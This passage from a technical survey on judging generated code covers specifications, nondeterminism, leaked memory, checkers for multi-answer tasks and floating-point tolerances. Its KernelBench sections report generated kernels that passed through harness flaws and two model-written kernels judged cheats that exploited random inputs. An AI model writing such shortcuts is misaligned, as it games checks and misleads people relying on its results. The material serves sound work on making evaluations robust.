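The simplest policy is to discard the input, as EvalPlus does. This works well for the median of an empty list, because that input reveals almost nothing about whether a candidate can compute medians. Discarding does more harm when the input is legal and only one detail is open, because the benchmark then also misses the errors that the input would have exposed. Discarding every test that PatchDiff found would let all 22 incorrect patches through. It is also risky to discard inputs automatically whenever the reference raises an error, because this would hide bugs that make the reference crash on legal inputs.

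Alternatively, a benchmark can keep the input and accept any behaviour on the disputed point. The harness still runs the candidate and can require that it finishes in time and leaves the list unchanged. Somebody has to decide exactly what is open, and leaving too much open causes false acceptances. For example, a candidate that returns 0 for the empty list would pass, although its caller might mistake the 0 for a real median. Ties require a task-specific checker that accepts each of the tied answers and nothing else.

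Requiring candidates to match the reference's behaviour takes no work from the maintainers and is the default, but it rejects some correct candidates. Counting as wrong every patch that PatchDiff flagged lowers the three tools' success rates by 17.3 percentage points on average, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate from the errors they could confirm that the rates are inflated by 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The policy makes sense when the candidate is supposed to replace the reference and users depend on the reference's quirks. In that case, the task description should state this requirement, and the model needs to see the reference or a description of those quirks.

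The remaining policy is to rewrite the task. If the prompt says "Return the median, or `None` if the list is empty", the empty list becomes a useful test, because a candidate that raises an error on it is now wrong. The EvalPlus maintainers did something similar when they corrected the prompt for HumanEval's problem 114. However, scores on a rewritten task can't be compared directly with old ones. Lim and colleagues had a model rewrite prompts to state the contracts explicitly. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt, judged on legal inputs only, fell by 4 to 7.5 percentage points across five models. The programs may have included checks that rejected legal inputs, or the longer prompts may have distracted the models. Even with the constraints stated, the programs rejected only 23% to 41% of the illegal inputs.

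Rewriting thousands of tasks by hand takes a lot of work, but a model could do it instead. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a contract from the task description, checks it against the description and passes both to the model that writes the code. No reference program is involved, so the model can't copy a reference's accidental choices into the contract, but the contract can still be wrong. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested 24 models on turning descriptions into formal conditions on inputs and outputs. None solved every task within ten attempts, and some of the conditions looked right but were not. Some of the wrong conditions would have passed the developers' own tests, and only additional generated tests rejected them.

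Leaving out conditions on inputs is especially harmful. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), models wrote conditions for HumanEval+ tasks. When they were prompted only for conditions on outputs, 73.6% to 89.0% of the results agreed with the available tests, but only 11.5% to 13.0% passed formal verification, which considers every input the contract allows. Prompting for conditions on inputs as well raised the share that passed verification to between 66.7% and 81.1%.

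A maintainer who rewrites a task by reading the reference's code can copy its bugs into the task. Liang and colleagues point out that a description generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the next model sees only the description. If the reference returns 0 for an empty list by accident, the new task will require 0. The missing information has to come from someone who knows what the program is for. In the Matplotlib case, one sentence about the canvas would have been enough to determine whether CodeStory's patch was correct, but the project's developers would have had to supply it.

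## Results that vary between runs or leak between programs

Even with a correct reference and a complete specification, the check can go wrong if a program gives different outputs for the same input. A candidate may then fail because it doesn't match an output that the reference might not produce again. Faulty code can also pass if something left over from the reference's run reaches the candidate.

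| Source of variation | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Dropout sets values in an array to zero at random | Seed the generator before each run |
| Hash order | A Python program prints a set of words | Fix the hash seed |
| Clocks | A function works out a person's age from today's date | Give both programs the same date |
| Thread scheduling | Two threads add results to one list as they finish | Collect the results in a fixed order |
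| Parallel GPU sums | Thousands of threads add numbers to one total as they finish | Add the numbers in a fixed order |
| Uninitialised memory | A program reserves an array, fills half of it and returns all of it | Clear the array first |

The harness (the software that runs the check) can control seeds and clocks from outside the programs, but thread order, summation order and uninitialised memory depend mostly on each program's own code.

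The order of addition can change a sum because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this effect, combined with threads that finish in varying order, as a common explanation for varying language model outputs. A GPU program that always adds in the same order doesn't have this problem.

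In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) took 2,638 generated kernels that another system had accepted as correct, ran each one five times and required identical bytes. Of these, 126 failed, which is 4.9% of the kernels to which the test applied. Some may differ only by harmless rounding. Five runs also easily miss rare variation, since a kernel that gives a different result once in 100 runs passes about 95% of the time.

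Individual verdicts can change between runs even when a benchmark's totals barely change. Shah and Shrestha counted the kernels that KernelBench's standard check accepted but their own tests rejected, and got 1,487 the first time and 1,482 when they repeated the whole comparison. More than five verdicts may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Running the reference against itself

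A simple way to find unstable results is to submit a copy of the reference as the candidate. The two programs are identical, so any failure comes from the check or from variation in the reference. If two runs agree on a random input with probability s, the copy passes n independent inputs with probability

sⁿ.

For s = 0.99 and n = 100, a perfect copy passes the check only 37% of the time. For it to pass 99% of the time, the reference has to agree with itself about 99.99% of the time.

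With a fixed set of tests, the average agreement can be misleading. Suppose 99 inputs always give the same output and one agrees only half the time. The average is 99.5%, so the formula predicts a pass rate of 61%, but the copy passes 50% of the time. Recording agreement for each input is better, and it also shows which input to repair or remove.

When a benchmark checks programs against a recorded output, the result depends on what the reference happened to return in that one run. Suppose the reference returns A in 90% of runs and B in the rest. An exact copy of the reference passes 90% of the time if the benchmark recorded A, but only 10% of the time if it recorded B. If the benchmark runs the reference live for each comparison instead, the two outputs agree 82% of the time.

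The self-agreement test needs many runs to detect rare variation. To have a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement that occurs in 1% of pairs, a maintainer needs about 300 pairs of runs. The runs must also resemble real use. Python keeps one hash seed for the life of a process, so running both copies in the same process can hide a difference that appears after a restart.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) used a related test, called a positive control, in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* They ran a hand-written kernel that they knew to be correct through their whole evaluation. This caught four of the ten measurement errors they made over 19 experiments.

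### Why a shared seed is not enough

A seeded random-number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each draw takes the next number from it. Two programs with the same seed get the same results only if they also use the numbers in the same order.

Suppose a task is to simulate two players who roll two dice each, and the seeded sequence is 3, 5, 2, 6. The reference rolls both dice for the first player and then both for the second, so the scores are 8 and 8. A candidate that alternates between the players gives 5 and 11. It simulates the game correctly, but an exact comparison rejects it. An extra draw could also cause a correct candidate to be rejected, because it would shift every later number.

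Neural networks have this problem because PyTorch layers fill their weights with random numbers when a program builds them. A KernelBench candidate builds its own version of the network and needs the same weights as the reference to produce matching output. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) shows a kernel for a three-dimensional convolution, written by a model trained to write kernels. The generated code fills the weights first and the bias (a number added to each output) second, as PyTorch does. Filling the bias first would be just as valid, but it would give different numbers and the kernel would fail the check.

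Agarwal and colleagues failed to reset the seed before building the candidate in their own evaluation of KernelBench tasks, so the candidate and the reference had different convolution weights. As a result, three convolution kernels that were correct to within rounding appeared to have errors of 140%.

A relative error near 141% may mean that the reference and the candidate have different weights and the kernel is correct, because two unrelated outputs would give about that error. Let y be the reference's output and ŷ the candidate's, and define the relative error as ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖. If the two outputs are independent, centred on zero and similar in size, ‖ŷ − y‖² is about 2‖y‖², so the relative error is about √2, or 141%.

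Agarwal and colleagues eventually confirmed 22 speedups, including three on convolutions that became visible only after they fixed this error and one other.

Setting the seed immediately before building each program fixes the problem if both programs draw random numbers in the same order. Copying the reference's weights into the candidate is safer, but both programs must store them in a compatible way. The harness can draw other random values once and pass them to both programs as inputs. In its kernel evaluation, *AdaExplore* (2026) starts both programs from identical initial inputs and derives a separate seed for each trial from one base seed.

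### Answers left in memory

Baronio and colleagues found a fault in KernelBench's original harness that let incomplete kernels pass. The harness ran the reference immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output array reused the memory that had held the reference's output. PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory for later use and doesn't normally clear it, so a new array can start with old contents.

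If a candidate kernel computes only the first 600 of 1,000 output values, the other 400 positions still contain the reference's answers. All 1,000 values therefore match and the kernel passes, as it would if it wrote nothing.

Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate first. The reference has not yet computed the answer for that input, so the candidate can't read it from memory (unless an earlier trial used the same input). This order carries a smaller risk if both programs share one input array, because the candidate can change the array before the reference reads it. In a ReLU task, a candidate could overwrite the input with zeros and return zeros, and the reference would then return zeros too, so the outputs would match. Giving each program its own copy of the input prevents this.

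A harness can also fill free GPU memory with NaN before the candidate runs. If the candidate leaves part of its output unwritten, that part is likely to contain NaN and fail the comparison.

Results can also leak between two calls to the same program. Shah and Shrestha found 25 kernels that returned their output in memory that a later call could overwrite. One matrix-multiplication kernel's recorded speedup of 4.04 times came from this shortcut. A harness would miss the fault if it compared each output immediately, but could detect it by saving several outputs and comparing them at the end, when the earlier ones may have changed.

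KernelBench also had a leak involving LSTMs, networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a state forward. If a program keeps that state after a run, the next run starts from a different point and the same input can give a different output. Zhang and colleagues report that a later version of the benchmark fixed this. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of that version, also describes support for a wider range of random test inputs. More inputs alone wouldn't stop a leak, because the reference can leave the correct answer in memory for each new input.

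### Randomness that hid wrong kernels

Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that ran faster than PyTorch and had passed the extra correctness tests. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and a manual review judged four of them to be cheats. One relied on a random reference and another on random inputs.

The random reference is a six-layer LSTM that processes 512 steps. It draws a random starting state when the caller doesn't supply one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote a version that starts from zeros. This version passed because the effect of an LSTM's starting state gradually fades, so the difference had almost disappeared by the last step. If the effect halved at each step, for example, a difference of 1 would shrink to about 0.001 after ten steps and be too small to measure after 512.

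Zhang and colleagues call this case borderline, and the speedup was small, at 1.02 times. At this sequence length, the comparison can't distinguish a random starting state from one of all zeros. A shorter sequence would expose the change, but two runs of the reference might then give different results unless they had the same starting state. The reference accepts that state as an argument, so a benchmark could supply it.

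The other cheat was a kernel for hinge loss, a measure of prediction error, written by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The input is a 32,768-by-32,768 table of predictions and a list of targets, each 1 or −1. The reference multiplies each column by that column's target, subtracts the results from 1, replaces negative values with zero and takes the average. The kernel uses each row's target instead.

This is a different calculation, but with independent random inputs the averages are almost the same. On KernelBench's standard inputs they would typically differ by about 0.00001, roughly a hundredth of the tolerance. The kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3 times.

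A small table with a pattern exposes the error. If both rows are (1, 0) and the targets are (1, −1), the reference returns 0.5 and the kernel returns 1. More random tables of the original size would probably not expose it, because the averaging hides the error each time.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompts for these tasks and asked for new kernels. The new kernels did not contain the shortcuts.

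### Seeds, repeated runs and separate processes

Fixed seeds make a disputed result easier to reproduce, but they don't control thread order or old memory contents. *RESOLVE* (2026) runs each kernel a fixed number of times on the same seeded input and hashes all the memory after each run. If the hashes differ, the input can't be the cause. This check also flags harmless rounding differences, so whether to require identical results is a separate decision.

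How a harness assigns seeds can also affect verdicts. In Shah and Shrestha's large audit, each worker process starts with one seed and runs its tests in a fixed order, so adding a test that draws random numbers would change the inputs for every later test. When they check their own kernels, they avoid this by deriving a separate seed from each test's name.

Repeating a check helps only if the rule for combining the results is sensible. Suppose a faulty candidate passes half the time. Accepting it if any of five runs passes raises its chance of acceptance to 97%, while requiring all five to pass lowers it to 3%. But if the reference is unstable, requiring five passes can also reject many correct candidates. A correct candidate that matches the reference 90% of the time would pass all five runs only 59% of the time. It makes sense to run the reference repeatedly first, repair or remove inputs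 that give unstable results, and then require the candidate to pass every run.

Separate processes protect the check from crashes and from state left by earlier programs. Baronio and colleagues isolated kernel evaluation so that an illegal memory access couldn't crash the training run, and Shah and Shrestha gave each kernel its own process. Zhang and colleagues instead cleared cached GPU memory and removed compiled code between evaluations.

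The reference needs its own process, with its output saved for comparison. Starting a new process for every candidate doesn't prevent the leak in KernelBench if the reference runs in that process first. New processes may also get different hash seeds, so the harness should set the seeds explicitly.

*KernelZero* (2026) reports that processes sharing a GPU can still interfere with each other or run out of memory, which makes both correctness and timing results unreliable. Its evaluation server therefore gives each GPU worker only one candidate at a time.

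### Outputs that should be random

Some tasks require output that varies between runs. A sampling kernel in a language model, for example, has to choose the next word at random according to given probabilities, so two correct kernels will often choose different words.

*FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) tests such kernels by comparing frequencies. It first calculates the expected distribution, q. If the options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the task allows only the two most likely, the expected probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. The benchmark then runs the kernel many times, records the observed frequencies f̂, and calculates the total variation distance:

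TVD = ½ Σ |f̂ᵢ − qᵢ|.

The kernel passes if this distance is below a chosen threshold.

A correct kernel can fail by chance. Suppose a kernel should choose between two options equally often, and it fails if either option's observed frequency differs from 0.5 by at least the threshold, 0.1. In 100 runs, a correct kernel has about a 5.7% chance of choosing one option at least 60 times and failing. A faulty kernel that chooses one option with probability 0.55 passes about 82% of the time. With 10,000 runs and a threshold of 0.03, both errors become very rare.

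The threshold also has to account for the number of options. With k equally likely options and N runs, where N is much larger than k, a correct kernel has an average distance of about 0.4√(k/N) by chance alone. For 1,000 options and 10,000 runs, that is about 0.13. A threshold of 0.03, which worked well for two options, would reject essentially every correct kernel in this case.

Testing more inputs makes a false alarm more likely, just as it makes a disagreement more likely in the self-agreement test. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% per test keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1% over 100 tests, but detecting small errors then takes more runs.

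A kernel's outputs can match the expected frequencies without being random. A kernel that alternates between two options gets a perfect score over an even number of runs, even though its next output is predictable. If the task requires independent choices, the benchmark also has to test the order in which they appear.

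## Tasks with several correct outputs

Two correct programs can give different outputs even when the task involves no randomness. They may give the same answer in different forms, such as `2.5` and `2.50`, or different answers, as when a task asks for any shortest route between two towns. A comparator can handle differences in form by converting both outputs to a standard form before comparing them. If the answers differ, it also has to use the input to check whether they are correct.

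### One answer in several forms

Exact matching, which requires identical outputs, rejects many harmless variations, but almost every variation that is harmless in one task matters in another.

| Difference | A task where it is harmless | A task where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Print three numbers | Draw a triangle out of spaces and stars |
| Letter case | Answer YES or NO | Decode a password |
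| List order | Return the elements two lists share, in any order | Return them sorted |
| Number format | Print an average | Print a price with exactly two decimals |
| Tuple or list | Return a pair of numbers | Return a key for a Python dictionary, which cannot be a list |

Let N(y) be the standard form into which a normalisation rule rewrites the output y. The rule is sound for a task if, for any two outputs y and y′,

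N(y) = N(y′) exactly when the specification treats y and y′ as the same.

A rule is too strict if it gives different forms to outputs that should count as the same, and it then causes false rejections. It is too loose if it gives one form to outputs that should count as different, which causes false acceptances. (Unlike the soundness of a test oracle, this condition rules out both errors.)

Comparing outputs character by character is too strict for most tasks. A program that prints a space after each number outputs `1 2 3 `, which does not match `1 2 3`. Removing spaces at the ends of lines before the comparison fixes this.

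Comparing outputs as sets of words can accept wrong answers in many tasks, because a set drops repeated words. Suppose the task is to list the prime factors of 12 in any order, including repeats. The correct answer `2 2 3` becomes the set {2, 3}. A candidate that prints the wrong answer `2 3` produces the same set and passes. Sorting the words instead would ignore their order but keep the repeated 2.

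A checker that compares Python values instead of printed text can still reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones, because it relies on Python's equality rules. Python treats `(1, 2)` and `[1, 2]` as different, which is too strict if the task only asks for a pair. It treats `True` and `1` as equal, so a function that should return a count can return `True` instead of `1` and still pass.

No normalisation rule can implement a numerical tolerance exactly. If the tolerance is 0.1, then 1.00 matches 1.08 and 1.08 matches 1.16. A rule would have to give all three the same standard form, but 1.00 and 1.16 should not match because they differ by 0.16.

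Because soundness depends on the task, a benchmark that applies one rule to every problem will probably misjudge some of them. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the main collections of programming problems, including APPS, a training collection of 10,000 problems, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,055, and found that most had no custom checkers. Without them, the shared comparator in the test code has to suit every problem that the builders keep. A stricter comparator rejects more correct answers to some problems, and a looser one accepts more wrong answers to others. A comparator that tries several rules and accepts the output if any of them matches has the same trade-off, because it accepts everything that its loosest rule accepts.

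CodeContests+ instead has a language model choose a comparator for each problem. For problems with one correct answer, the model picks from a short list that includes comparing whole numbers, decimals at one of three precisions, yes-or-no answers without regard to case, and the full text. Another option compares the words and treats all whitespace as a separator. This suits most problems, but the model has to avoid it when line breaks matter. If a task asks for teams with one team per line, `1 2` on the first line and `3` on the second is a different answer from `1` on the first and `2 3` on the second, but comparing only the words would treat them as the same.

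### Answers that differ in substance

Suppose a task asks for any shortest path from point 1 to point 4 in a graph with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. There are two shortest paths, one through point 2 and one through point 3. The reference tries lower-numbered points first and prints `1 2 4`. A candidate that tries higher-numbered points first prints `1 3 4`, which is also correct, but exact matching rejects it.

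Normalisation can't solve this. If the graph had no edge between 3 and 4, the output `1 3 4` would be wrong, and nothing in the two outputs shows whether that edge exists. The comparator therefore has to be a checker, which reads the input as well. For this task, it can work as follows:

1. Read the output as whole numbers separated by spaces. Reject it if it is empty or contains anything else.
2. Reject it if any number is not a point in the graph.
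3. Reject it unless the first number is 1 and the last is 4.
4. Look up each pair of neighbouring numbers in the input. Reject the output if the graph has no edge between them.
5. Count the steps. Reject the output if there are more than the minimum, which the checker finds by searching the graph itself (2 in this case).

Both `1 2 4` and `1 3 4` pass. The output `1 4` fails at step 4 because the graph has no edge between 1 and 4. The output `1 2 3 4` is a real path but has three edges instead of two, so it fails at step 5. Omitting either step would make the checker accept one of these wrong outputs. With all five steps, the checker accepts every shortest path and rejects all other outputs.

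Storing a list of all correct answers would also work for this graph, but such lists quickly become too long. Joining 20 copies of the graph end to end gives 2²⁰ shortest paths, more than a million. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, which puts tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. A set of n tasks can have up to n! valid orders, or about 3.6 million for ten tasks with no dependencies. A checker only has to confirm that the order includes every task once and puts each one after the tasks it depends on.

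### How many problems need a checker

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running and judging large numbers of generated programs, estimates how often exact matching is unsuitable. The estimate is based on 34,757 Python problems from a public training collection. A language model, Qwen3-235B, classified each problem by whether its description allows any of several answers or asks for a certain numerical precision.

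It labelled 14.57% of the problems, or about 5,060, as needing a checker. Of these, 78.26% allow several outputs and 21.74% need a numerical tolerance. For the problems that need a checker, 59.01% of the reference solutions failed exact matching against the recorded outputs, so a benchmark or training run that used exact matching would mark them wrong.

The 14.57% figure depends on the accuracy of the model's labels, which Zheng and colleagues don't report comparing with human ones. A model that reads only the description can easily miss that a problem has several answers if the description doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several solutions. The equivalent share in the ScaleBox survey, which also drew on other sites, is 11.4%. Both figures may therefore be right, but neither is precise.

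The 59.01% may also include reference solutions that failed because they were wrong. ScaleBox's training data gives some idea of how many were right. In a filtered set of 26,000 problems, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled 2,800 as needing a checker. For 1,200 of these, or 43%, the reference solution failed exact matching but passed a generated checker. This figure comes from a different selection of problems and depends on the generated checkers being right, but it suggests that exact matching very often rejects correct solutions to problems that need a checker.

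The lack of checkers also affected CodeContests, an older collection whose problems Wang and colleagues reused for CodeContests+. They ran up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect contestant submissions on each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of both the correct and the incorrect submissions. Wang and colleagues blame invalid test inputs and missing checkers but don't report how much each contributed. Either way, many of these problems would be useless for training because almost no submissions pass.

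### Generating checkers with a language model

Writing thousands of checkers by hand would take a lot of work, so several teams have had language models write them. The main difficulty is verifying the checkers, because a faulty one can misjudge every candidate program for its problem.

In CodeContests+, a model reads the problem and determines whether it has several solutions. If so, the model writes a checker that receives the input, the candidate's output and the reference's output. To test the checker, Wang and colleagues give it the sample output from the problem description as both the candidate's output and the reference's. If the checker rejects this, the model receives the details and revises the checker.

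This test catches checkers that crash or misread the output format, but a checker that accepts everything passes. So does one that requires an exact match, since the two outputs in the test are identical. For the graph task, a checker that accepts only `1 2 4` would pass if that was the sample output. This gap is serious because Wang and colleagues found that the generated checkers' mistakes more often involved rejecting correct answers than accepting wrong ones. They acknowledge that the model still fails to write a correct checker for some problems.

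Fu and colleagues create the checkers for their training set, Klear-CodeTest, in two stages. A model writes each checker, then a model is asked to review it for logical errors and correct the code. They tested this on 700 problems that need a checker, with 100 test cases per problem, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of them. The first stage produced 334 valid checkers, and the review raised the number to 426. Most of the corrections made the validity tests stricter or the error tolerances more reasonable.

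The review helped, but 274 of the 700 problems (39%) still had no valid checker. The 95% threshold is also fairly lenient. A checker that wrongly rejects correct answers on 4% of test cases counts as valid, but with a reward that requires passing every test case, a correct candidate tested on 100 cases would almost always fail.

Zheng and colleagues, who wanted checkers for training rewards, use a stricter test. The model receives one example problem with its checker, then writes a Python checker for the new problem. ScaleBox tests whether this checker accepts the output of a known correct solution and rejects empty or known incorrect outputs. If the checker fails either part, the model writes another.

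Requiring rejections removes checkers that accept everything, but a checker that demands an exact match can still pass if the known solution prints the recorded output. The test is more informative for the 1,200 problems where the reference solution failed exact matching, because the checker has to accept an answer that differs from the recorded one. A benchmark builder could get the same benefit for other problems by collecting correct solutions whose outputs differ. For the graph task, this means testing the checker on both `1 2 4` and `1 3 4`, along with near misses such as `1 4` and `1 2 3 4`.

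### ScaleBox's fidelity test

Zheng and colleagues measured the accuracy of their checkers on 27 difficult problems from AetherCode, a benchmark of contest problems with human-written checkers. A model had up to 20 attempts to write a checker for each problem. Zheng and colleagues then ran the checkers that passed validation on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions, using the human-written checkers' verdicts as ground truth.

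| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct submissions accepted | Incorrect submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

The checkers accepted between 11.5% and 15.8% of the incorrect submissions, while they rejected between 3.7% and 10% of the correct ones. The false acceptances matter more than they may seem to, because a model that is learning hard problems writes many more wrong programs than right ones. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and 100 are correct. At GPT-5.2's rates, the checkers would accept about 96 of the correct programs and about 122 of the wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted programs would be wrong. (Many of those wrong programs might fail more obviously than the ones in the test, which would make the true figure lower.)

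The percentages are also less certain than 529 submissions would normally make them, because the submissions cover only 27 problems. The test had about ten correct submissions per problem, and GPT-5.2's 3.7% false rejection rate amounts to about ten of the 269 correct submissions. A single checker that rejected every correct submission to its problem could therefore account for all of GPT-5.2's false rejections. One or two more bad checkers could explain the difference between 96.3% and 90%. The best current models are stronger than all four tested and would probably do better.

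The rates cover only checkers that passed validation. If a model fails to write a valid checker for a problem in 20 attempts, that problem has no checker to test, so the table may overstate how well the method works across a whole collection.

### Searching for faults in checkers

A fixed set of test outputs can miss checker faults that appear only with unusual answers. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for these faults. The model reads the problem and the checker's code, then proposes a small input with one wrong output and one right output. The wrong output should resemble a valid answer, for example by having the correct format but violating one condition. The right output should be valid but likely to expose a rigid checker, for example by differing from the reference's answer.

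If the checker accepts the wrong output or rejects the right one, the model rewrites the checker using the failed case, and the search starts again. The process ends after a set number of unsuccessful attacks in a row.

The model may be wrong about which output is right, and a mistake would damage a working checker. To reduce this risk, Shi and colleagues restrict the attacks to small inputs and require the model to derive the right output step by step. A separate model then checks the reasoning before anything changes. People intervened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where checking an answer itself requires a difficult algorithm. They also reviewed every checker that the process had changed, so the results don't show what the method would achieve without people.

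One of the faulty checkers in CodeContests+ was for Codeforces 25B, a simple problem that asks for a phone number to be split into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. For example, `12345` can become `12-345` or `123-45`. The original checker removes all spaces from the output, splits it at the hyphens, tests the length of each group and confirms that the digits match the phone number. Because it removes spaces, it wrongly accepts `1 2-345`. It also accepts `12-345-`, because the C++ function that splits the text does not return an empty group after a final hyphen.

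Shi and colleagues' replacement checks every character and counts the empty group after a final hyphen, so it rejects both outputs. However, it also rejects `12-345` followed by a space, although many judges would ignore the space. If the specification allows a space at the end of a line, this is a false rejection.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a checker. They published rates rather than a count of the faulty checkers they found. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

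| Version of the tests | Correct submissions accepted | Incorrect submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 95.34% | 82.18% |
| With better filtering of invalid inputs | 95.50% | 82.08% |
| With repaired checkers | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| With new inputs designed to expose faults | 96.38% | 96.05% |

On these problems, repairing the checkers removed about a quarter of the remaining false rejections, lowering them from 4.50% to 3.38% of correct submissions, but only about a ninth of the false acceptances. Adding new inputs cut false acceptances from about 16% of incorrect submissions to 4%, so most of them occurred because the tests lacked inputs that exposed the bugs.

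### Using the reference's output in a checker

The checkers in CodeContests+ and ScaleBox receive both the candidate's output and the reference's. Whether a checker should use the reference's output depends on the task.

A checker can judge a topological order or a split phone number from the input alone. For these tasks, it should not consult the reference's output, which is just one of the valid answers, because comparing any detail of it with the candidate's can only cause errors. ScaleBox's instructions to the model are somewhat risky here. They ask for a program that tests whether the candidate's answer "is as valid as the stdout", meaning the recorded output, and suggest using that output to save computation. A model could easily write a checker that compares more of the recorded output than it should.

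For other tasks, the reference's output contains information that would take a lot of computation to reproduce. The checker for the graph task could take the minimum length from the reference's path instead of searching the graph. This saves little work in the graph task, but for some optimisation problems, finding the best value is as hard as the original task, while testing a proposed solution is easy. If a candidate outputs "impossible", there is no solution to test, so the checker has to solve the problem itself or rely on the reference.

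If the checker relies on the reference, the reference's mistakes can affect the verdict. Suppose a faulty reference prints `1 2 3 4`, which has three steps. A checker that requires exactly three steps rejects the correct answer `1 3 4`. One that requires at most three accepts it, but also accepts `1 2 3 4` from a candidate. Both checkers can give wrong verdicts, but the second can reveal the fault. If a candidate's path passes steps 1 to 4 of the check and is shorter than the reference's, the reference must be wrong, and the harness can report this instead of giving a verdict.

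Checkers can also validate the reference's output before using it. Both versions of the phone-number checker run the same tests on the reference's answer as on the candidate's, and never compare the two. A wrong reference then produces an error that the maintainer can investigate.

To save time, ScaleBox tries exact matching first and runs the checker only if that fails. The checker can therefore overturn a rejection but not an acceptance. This is safe if every recorded output is valid, but if one is wrong, a candidate with the same mistake passes on the exact match. Running the checker once on each recorded output beforehand would catch this and take little time.

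*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that solve contest problems and write their own tests. To confirm that a test's expected output is right, the system uses a custom checker if it can, then a run of a known correct solution, and exact matching only as a last resort. If a problem has several correct answers and no checker has confirmed any of the tests, the system discards them all and tries again with a different approach. This rule prevents it from silently falling back on exact matching for problems where that doesn't work, but some problems may end up without tests.

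### Leaving out problems with several answers

Some benchmarks avoid checkers by excluding the problems that need them. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, did this when they selected 500 Codeforces problems. They then ran ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and required identical outputs. This comparison can catch problems with several correct outputs that the initial exclusion missed, but it may miss some where all ten solutions follow the same convention.

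Exclusion makes verdicts more reliable but narrows what the benchmark measures. It would remove about one problem in seven at the rate in the ScaleBox survey, and at least one in four at Wang and colleagues' estimate for Codeforces. The removed problems belong to particular kinds of task, such as constructing an arrangement, finding a route or drawing up a schedule. A model could be poor at all of these and still score well, and it would get no practice on them if the same problems were excluded from training.

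Writing checkers by hand may be worth the effort for a small benchmark. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Beyond the Verdict* from 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, six of which allow several valid outputs. Experienced competitive programmers wrote checkers for those six. The team tested each checker on the judging system they planned to use, then rejudged all their candidate programs and kept only those whose new scores matched their official ones. Excluding the six problems would have removed between 90 and 180 of the benchmark's 900 candidate programs.

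A benchmark can also keep the problem and drop only the inputs that have several correct answers. If the graph in the example had no edge between 1 and 3, `1 2 4` would be the only shortest path and exact matching would work. However, a candidate that crashes whenever two paths tie would then pass. The inputs to drop can also be hard to identify. Fu and colleagues' filter, which keeps an input only if two known solutions agree, catches only some of them. If both solutions try lower-numbered points first, they both print `1 2 4` for the original graph, so the filter keeps that input and a correct candidate that prints `1 3 4` fails under exact matching.

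Finally, the maintainer can change the task so that only one answer is correct, for example by asking for the shortest path that comes first in numerical order. Exact matching then works on every input, including ties, and nobody has to write a checker. But the new task is slightly harder because a program has to find a specific shortest path instead of any one of them. On large graphs, a search that stops at the first shortest path it finds may no longer be enough.

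## How floating-point tolerances accept wrong results and reject right ones

Programs that calculate with decimal numbers rarely return the exact answer, because computers round the result of nearly every step. Two correct programs can therefore return slightly different numbers. Exact matching would reject most correct programs, so the usual comparator accepts any difference up to a tolerance. A single tolerance can easily cause both false rejections, when it is smaller than the rounding error of a correct program, and false acceptances, when it is larger than the error that a bug introduces.

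### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format (fp32) has 24, and the two 16-bit formats have fewer: fp16 has 11 and bf16 has 8. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore widen as the numbers grow. Around 100,000,000, fp32 can represent only multiples of 8, so the 1 disappears in the earlier example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸.

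Rounding a number z to the nearest value in a format with p digits gives z(1 + ε), where |ε| is at most u = 2⁻ᵖ. This limit, the unit roundoff, is about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ for fp32 and 0.4% for bf16. (Numbers close to the bottom of a format's range can lose more.)

One rounding rarely matters, but a long sum involves many. Adding 1,000 ones in bf16, one at a time, gives 256. Above 256, bf16 numbers are 2 apart, so 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties rounds it to 256, so the total stays there however many more ones are added. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, notes that typical kernels avoid such losses by converting bf16 inputs to fp32, adding them in fp32, and rounding to bf16 only when storing the result.

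The rounding error in a sum depends on the size of the terms, not the size of the result. For n terms, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, and usually closer to √n·u times that sum because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When large terms cancel, as in the 10⁸ example, an error that is small relative to the terms can be as large as the result.

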